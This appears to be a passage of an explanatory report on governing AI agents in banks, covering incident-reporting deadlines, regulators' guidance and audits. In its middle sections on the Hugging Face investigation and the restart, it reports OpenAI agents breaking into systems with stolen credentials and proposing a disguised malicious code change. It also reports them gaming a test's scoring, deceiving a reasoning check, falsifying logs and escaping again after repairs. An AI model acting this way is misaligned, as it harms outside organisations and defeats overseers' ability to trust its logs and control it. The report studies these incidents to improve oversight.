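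The bank should rate an incident by how far the agent exceeded its authority as well as by the damage done. If an agent opens a stranger's account, it has shown that it can get into other people's accounts, even if it finds nothing of interest. The compliance officer should phone urgent notices to a named person and keep trying until somebody confirms receipt. The first message can be brief and say what remains uncertain.

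Other AI companies have been slow too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened, although that interval doesn't show when Anthropic detected the breaches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they occurred.

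### Reporting deadlines in Europe

EU law sets much shorter deadlines for banks than for most providers of AI systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology failures at banks and other financial firms, while the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk.

| Rule | Who reports to the authorities | Deadline for the first report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, major incidents | Banks and other financial firms | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 17 January 2025 |
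| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |

After the initial notification, DORA requires an update within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the update. This order suits incidents involving agents well, because a bank usually knows that something is wrong long before it knows why. DORA also requires a firm to tell its customers without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests.

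DORA would require an EU bank to report a major failure of its refund agent, even if no attack was involved. One test for a major incident is whether losses exceed €100,000. A fault that paid ten unwarranted refunds a second would exceed that amount in about four minutes, though the incident would also have to meet other tests. The AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems would probably not apply, because the Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring but not refunds.

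The AI Act also restricts how providers may repair high-risk systems. A provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes before informing the authorities. A provider that rushes out a fix could therefore break the law by destroying evidence.

For the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary EU code of practice replaces "undue delay" with specific limits, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face would have met all of these deadlines, if they were counted from when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Its notice to Australia would have missed even the 15-day deadline. These laws require reports to European authorities, not to a foreign government whose website an agent has entered, so they are used here only for comparison.

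All the fixed deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident or classifies it, so none would have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI didn't know that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. Such a deadline can even discourage a company from looking for incidents, because it never has to report one that nobody finds. A bank could offset that by testing how well it detects violations, for example by having validators stage a harmless one each month and recording how long it takes the compliance officer to hear about it.

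On 16 September OpenAI set its own deadlines for publishing incidents in which its models act against its intentions. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) adds that an incident needn't have harmed anyone. That is a better threshold than damage alone. But complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations, as the Hugging Face and Medicare cases would have. The people who most need a prompt warning could therefore wait longest, unless OpenAI notifies them separately from the public.

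### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This was separate from their review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

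On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI eventually gave them a much broader set. They ended up with roughly 1,300 records, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They revised their report substantially as the evidence grew, so an inquiry limited to the original two days would have produced a weaker account.

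Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's own report, which came out on the same day, gave no total. The two reports also partly disagreed about the motive. OpenAI described agents trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fake a pass on tasks they believed impossible. If that is right, hiding the solutions more carefully wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack. The agents also went to great lengths to deceive a check on how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI hadn't switched that check on.

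The most important difference is that OpenAI said none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors saw, while Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records the team examined. Those records showed one command when the agent had run another. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant that the logs accurately captured what the agents received back, but an investigator who trusted those logs could still be wrong about what the agents did. The falsifications the team found were small, obvious experiments, and the team couldn't rule out subtler ones.

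The team's review had other limitations. The team couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and its records covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model had powered about 5% of the agents involved. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

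OpenAI also limited the questions. The agreed scope excluded its safeguards, its response, its planned repairs and how the behaviour had developed in training. As a result, no independent party has established why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the only detailed account of that decision comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a description of the scope and terms. The team said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The team also admitted that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of its drafting, though it stood by its findings. An investigator who refuses payment avoids one source of pressure, but still has a reason to be tactful if they depend on the company for future access.

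A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study their training data.

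A bank can set the terms of an investigation before anything goes wrong. The investigator should choose which records to examine, question staff about their decisions as well as the agent about its actions, and report to the board without needing the agent's owner to approve. Validators who missed the fault also have a stake in the findings, so someone else should lead the investigation.

### Permission to restart

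On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the software store. It closed the routes they had used, withdrew their credentials, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

The repairs addressed how the agents had got out, but not why they were trying to. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the messages. Someone with the power to refuse a restart might have asked what the agents had been saying to each other.

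If the update made the refund agent give in to customers who insist, lowering its cap from £200 to £50 would reduce the losses, but the agent would still give in. Its validators should reproduce the fault in a test, then check that the repaired version passes that test and all the earlier ones.

If the provider still offers version 4.2 of the model, which the validators have already approved, going back to it may be the quickest safe option. The validators would first need to clear any notes the faulty version left in the agent's memory. If they never find the cause, the chief risk officer could still allow a restart with narrower permissions, such as small refunds for double charges that the card records confirm. In either case, the agent should start again at 500 refunds a day, with employees checking every one.

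## What do regulators ask for today?

Most of the controls described so far are good practice, not legal duties. Financial regulators do ask for some of them, but mainly through guidance, which tells a bank what its supervisor hopes to find without creating a rule that the bank can break. These are the main texts that could apply to a bank's AI agents:

| Text | Whom it covers | Does it bind? | Applies from |
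|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | 17 April 2026 |
| OCC examiner framework (US) | Examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks | No | 4 November 2026 |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Banks, building societies and large investment firms that use their own models to calculate capital | No, but supervisors expect firms to follow it | 17 May 2024 |
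| The FCA's AI paper (UK) | Firms that the FCA regulates | No | October 2026 |
| AI risk guidelines (Singapore) | All financial institutions | No, but they would inform supervision | 12 months after the final version, as proposed in November 2025 |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies | No, but supervisors expect firms to follow it | 1 May 2027 |
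| Draft on credit models (India) | Banks and other lenders | Not as a draft | Published August 2024 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Providers and operators | Yes, with fines | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The AI Act is the only legislation in the table, and its strictest duties wouldn't apply to the refund agent.

### The American exclusion

The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies excluded agents from their April guidance, SR 26-2, in a footnote. They call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. If a conventional statistical model gives the refund agent a fraud score for each customer, SR 26-2 applies to that model but not to the agent that acts on the score.

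The guidance also leaves out software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would not cover a simple program that pays every refund under £20, even though no person approves the payments.

RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, reported in April that the agencies planned to ask the public for information about the risks of AI models. That joint request doesn't appear to have come out by late November. The FDIC has published its own request, but it is about how the agency examines banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC mentions agentic AI and asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

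### What the OCC tells its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The title is misleading because the OCC (2026), following an executive order published on 2 October, uses "super intelligence" for everything the government used to call artificial intelligence, along with its potential. The term therefore includes a bank's customer-service chatbot. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

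The OCC groups the framework's 16 components, such as privacy, testing and vendor risk, under six pillars. Some components belong to two pillars. Human oversight, for example, comes under both control and oversight. The right-hand column shows what the refund agent's bank could offer an examiner.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Possible evidence for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | The written mandate |
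| Risk | The consequences if it acts wrongly | The largest possible daily loss |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | A £200 cap in the payment system |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named owner, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | The time it took to stop the agent in a drill |
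| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Recent test results and an independent audit |

The OCC's central idea is that controls could become stricter as the potential harm from an agent's failure or misuse grows. It suggests judging risk by the possible consequences, the authority the bank has given the agent and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. SR 26-2 would leave out that simple agent, so the OCC has included a kind of system that could easily have gone unexamined.

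Examiners can also sort each use of AI into one of four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 1 covers critical uses with significant autonomy, while Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Steptoe lists seven factors for choosing the tier: the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well staff can explain the output, and where the system came from.

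The refund agent would probably belong in one of the top two tiers, because it pays customers without approval and reads their data. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents among the uses that may attract closer attention. It also notes that the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor a fixed set of controls for each tier. Having no formula avoids the odd results that Narayanan and Nagaraj's can give, but two examiners could reasonably put the same agent in different tiers, and the bank would have no way to show which was right.

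### Validation, oversight and escalation under the framework

The OCC points examiners towards tests with hostile inputs and checks for invented facts, because validating an agent once may not be enough, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. Greenberg Traurig adds that the methods include using one language model to judge another's output. It also says that some consequential, autonomous or rapidly changing uses may need more frequent audits or independent challenge. Banks should be careful when using language models as judges, because they may share the agent's errors.

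On human oversight, the OCC distinguishes between a person who approves an action before it happens and one who watches a running system and can intervene. Either person needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to refuse or halt an action. Greenberg Traurig reports that high-volume approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene, may undermine this oversight. The experiments on reviewers support the warning and suggest that an examiner should ask for the reviewers' measured catch rate instead of a list of their qualifications.

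The OCC also warns that an agent can do the wrong thing while still running normally in a technical sense. A bank that plans only for outages wouldn't be ready for that. The suggested safeguards include rate limits, circuit breakers (which cut a system off automatically), kill switches, tested substitutes and procedures for compensating customers. According to a second National Law Review article, the framework also covers suspending an agent and preserving the relevant records. The framework creates no requirements, so banks have no deadline for any of these steps.

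Inventories get less attention. None of the 16 components mentions inventories in its title. The two law firms' articles recommend listing every use of AI, with its owner and permissions, but that is their own advice. This is a weakness in a framework built on risk tiers, because an examiner can't put an agent in a tier if the bank doesn't know it exists.

The bank stays accountable for an agent it buys, even if the AI is hidden inside a supplier's product and comes from a company the bank has no contract with. Greenberg Traurig calls these arrangements "nested". The framework also covers notice of changes to a vendor's model, which would help the bank follow its plan for revalidating the refund agent.

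### How much force does non-binding guidance have?

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and that examiners should adjust their reviews to each bank's size and complexity, including at small community banks. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks don't have to decide how much AI risk they are willing to take overall, although they do have to for lending.

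Still, a bank can expect regulators to ask about its agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from October, says the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they approve and monitor agents' actions, whether they can trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment. But the board member would ask much the same questions about the refund agent, and a bank that couldn't answer them would gain little by pointing out that the framework isn't binding.

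Banks that the OCC doesn't supervise may get similar questions from state examiners. Steptoe reports that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own AI framework for them in September 2026.

### The United Kingdom

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, on managing model risk, is the closest British equivalent to the old American guidance. It asks firms to keep a full inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them, and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole system. Firms also need a way to escalate exceptions, such as a model in use before anyone has validated it.

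SS1/23 doesn't exclude generative AI. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so a bank would struggle to argue that a language model falls outside it. However, the PRA wrote the statement in 2023 with models in mind, not software that acts on its own. A bank could follow it by validating the refund agent's language model and still leave out the payment tool and the permissions, which determine how much damage the agent can do. The statement also applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital using their own models, so it doesn't cover many smaller banks.

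The FCA's October paper creates no new requirements, but the rules behind its case studies are binding. One is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If the refund agent wrongly turned away customers in financial difficulty, the FCA would have to rely on a rule like this to take action against the bank. The paper would still make it harder for the bank to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

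### Singapore, Canada and India

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed its AI risk guidelines in November 2025. Unlike the American agencies, it included generative AI and agents from the start. Institutions would have to identify where they use AI, keep an accurate inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards would depend on the rating. The guidelines are separate from SAFR, the design for runtime checks that MAS published in July 2026.

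Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, OSFI, completed Guideline E-23 in September 2025 and gave institutions until May 2027 to prepare. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. OSFI asks institutions for an enterprise-wide model inventory, independent review, and monitoring with a procedure for dealing with models that perform badly. It also asks them to give each model a risk rating based partly on its autonomy, so an agent that pays refunds on its own should get a higher rating than the same language model used to draft letters.

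The Reserve Bank of India's 2024 draft is narrower. It covers only models used in credit decisions, so it wouldn't apply to the refund agent. Lenders would need to have a board-approved policy and to have each model independently validated before use and at least once a year afterwards. The annual review is stricter than anything in SR 26-2, but an agent's provider may update its model several times between reviews.

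These three regulators and the PRA broadly agree that a firm should list its systems, rate their risks and have someone independent examine them. They disagree with the American agencies mainly about whether guidance written for models can also cover agents. Applying that guidance to agents gives banks something to work from immediately, but it fits poorly wherever an agent's permissions matter more than its model.

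### The EU's binding duties

The AI Act divides duties for a high-risk system between its provider and its operator, which the Act calls a deployer. Assessing the creditworthiness of loan applicants is on the high-risk list, so if a European bank uses an agent to do this, the agent's provider must design it to log events automatically and to let people oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand the agent's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The provider must also monitor how the agent performs after it goes on sale.

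The bank has to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the agent. If the agent presents a serious enough risk, the bank must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. The bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes.

The Act requires operators to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That could be too short for credit decisions, because a borrower may take two years to default, and by then the bank might have deleted the record of how the agent reached its decision. Other financial rules may require the bank to keep the records longer, and doing so would be sensible even if they don't.

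The Act is much weaker on independent validation. For credit scoring, the provider can assess its own system against the requirements without an outside body. A bank could therefore comply with the strictest law in the table without having anyone independent test its agent, though it would still answer to its financial supervisor. The Act also does not require a private bank to keep a register of all its agents, although providers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database.

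The postponement to December 2027 also means a bank could start using a credit-scoring agent now and replace its model several times before these duties apply.

### Duties on AI developers

The requirements above apply mainly to the organisation that uses an agent, except for the AI Act's duties on providers. Checks on the provider can cover what a bank using the agent can't see, such as whether the provider's staff ignored a warning.

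In the United States, Illinois will require independent audits of AI developers from 2028, and California has decided to set up a registry of auditors. A registry helps developers and regulators find auditors and could exclude those who do poor work. But certification did little to keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them. The first things to check in the American schemes are therefore who picks the auditor, who sets the fee and who can read the full report.

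At the federal level, the arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that hires a lenient auditor arguably complies with it. The accord may still have some value if it makes outside audits normal among the largest developers before any law requires them. A company that dropped its auditor would at least have to explain why.

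A bank still needs its own validation even after a thorough audit of the developer, because the developer has never seen the bank's refund policy.

### Principles or detailed rules?

Regulators could write detailed rules for agents, such as a limit on how long stopping one may take, or they could set principles and let each bank work out the details. The US agencies prefer principles, mainly because the technology changes quickly. Stanley (2026) says in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the agencies have signalled definitive guidance would be impractical, but he argues that banks still have to face the risks. The OCC intends to update its framework regularly.

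In 2023 the agencies issued guidance on suppliers and other third parties, which they now propose to replace. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the agencies say that banks often read the 2023 text as prescriptive, and that some applied heightened oversight to every supplier regardless of risk. The same could easily happen with AI agents, and it would be expensive. Suppose a bank has 1,000 agents, of which 50 could do serious harm, and a full validation takes 200 hours while a light check takes five. Fully validating every agent would take 200,000 hours, compared with 14,750 if the bank fully validated only those 50 and gave the rest a light check. Validators would also have more time to examine the dangerous agents properly.

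Banks have mostly welcomed the lighter approach. The American Bankers Association said the April guidance made room for responsible innovation, according to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article agrees that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment, but objects to removing the framework without replacing it.

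According to the article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies called it "guidance". Banks had treated it as a rule for years. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking about generative AI after its exclusion, and the October questions to banks support this prediction. If so, banks still face expectations but have to guess what they are, which is arguably worse for a cautious bank than a clear rule. The OCC's framework reduces the guesswork, but only for banks that the OCC supervises.

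Other critics want binding law or stronger supervisors. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Those policies are a serious problem for the principles-based approach because, when standards are vague, much depends on an examiner who can look at an agent, decide that its controls are inadequate and insist on changes. If the agencies loosen the rules and also make it harder for examiners to object, a bank with a badly controlled agent may face neither a rule nor an effective challenge.

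Detailed rules have a mixed record in electronic trading. The SEC's market access rule didn't prevent Knight Capital's failure, but it gave the SEC a firm basis for a penalty and specified the controls every other broker had to have. Rules can also lock in a poor control. Requiring a person to approve every refund above £20, for example, would be expensive and would probably still let many errors through.

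The choice doesn't have to be the same for every control. Methods for testing language models are changing quickly, and a regulator that prescribed one today would probably regret it. But whichever model its agents use, a bank needs to know which agents it runs, be able to stop them, and keep records they can't alter. Those duties would be much easier to write into a rule, particularly if the rule specified a result that an examiner could test. For example, a requirement that the bank be able to stop any payment agent within five minutes would still make sense after the provider replaced the model.
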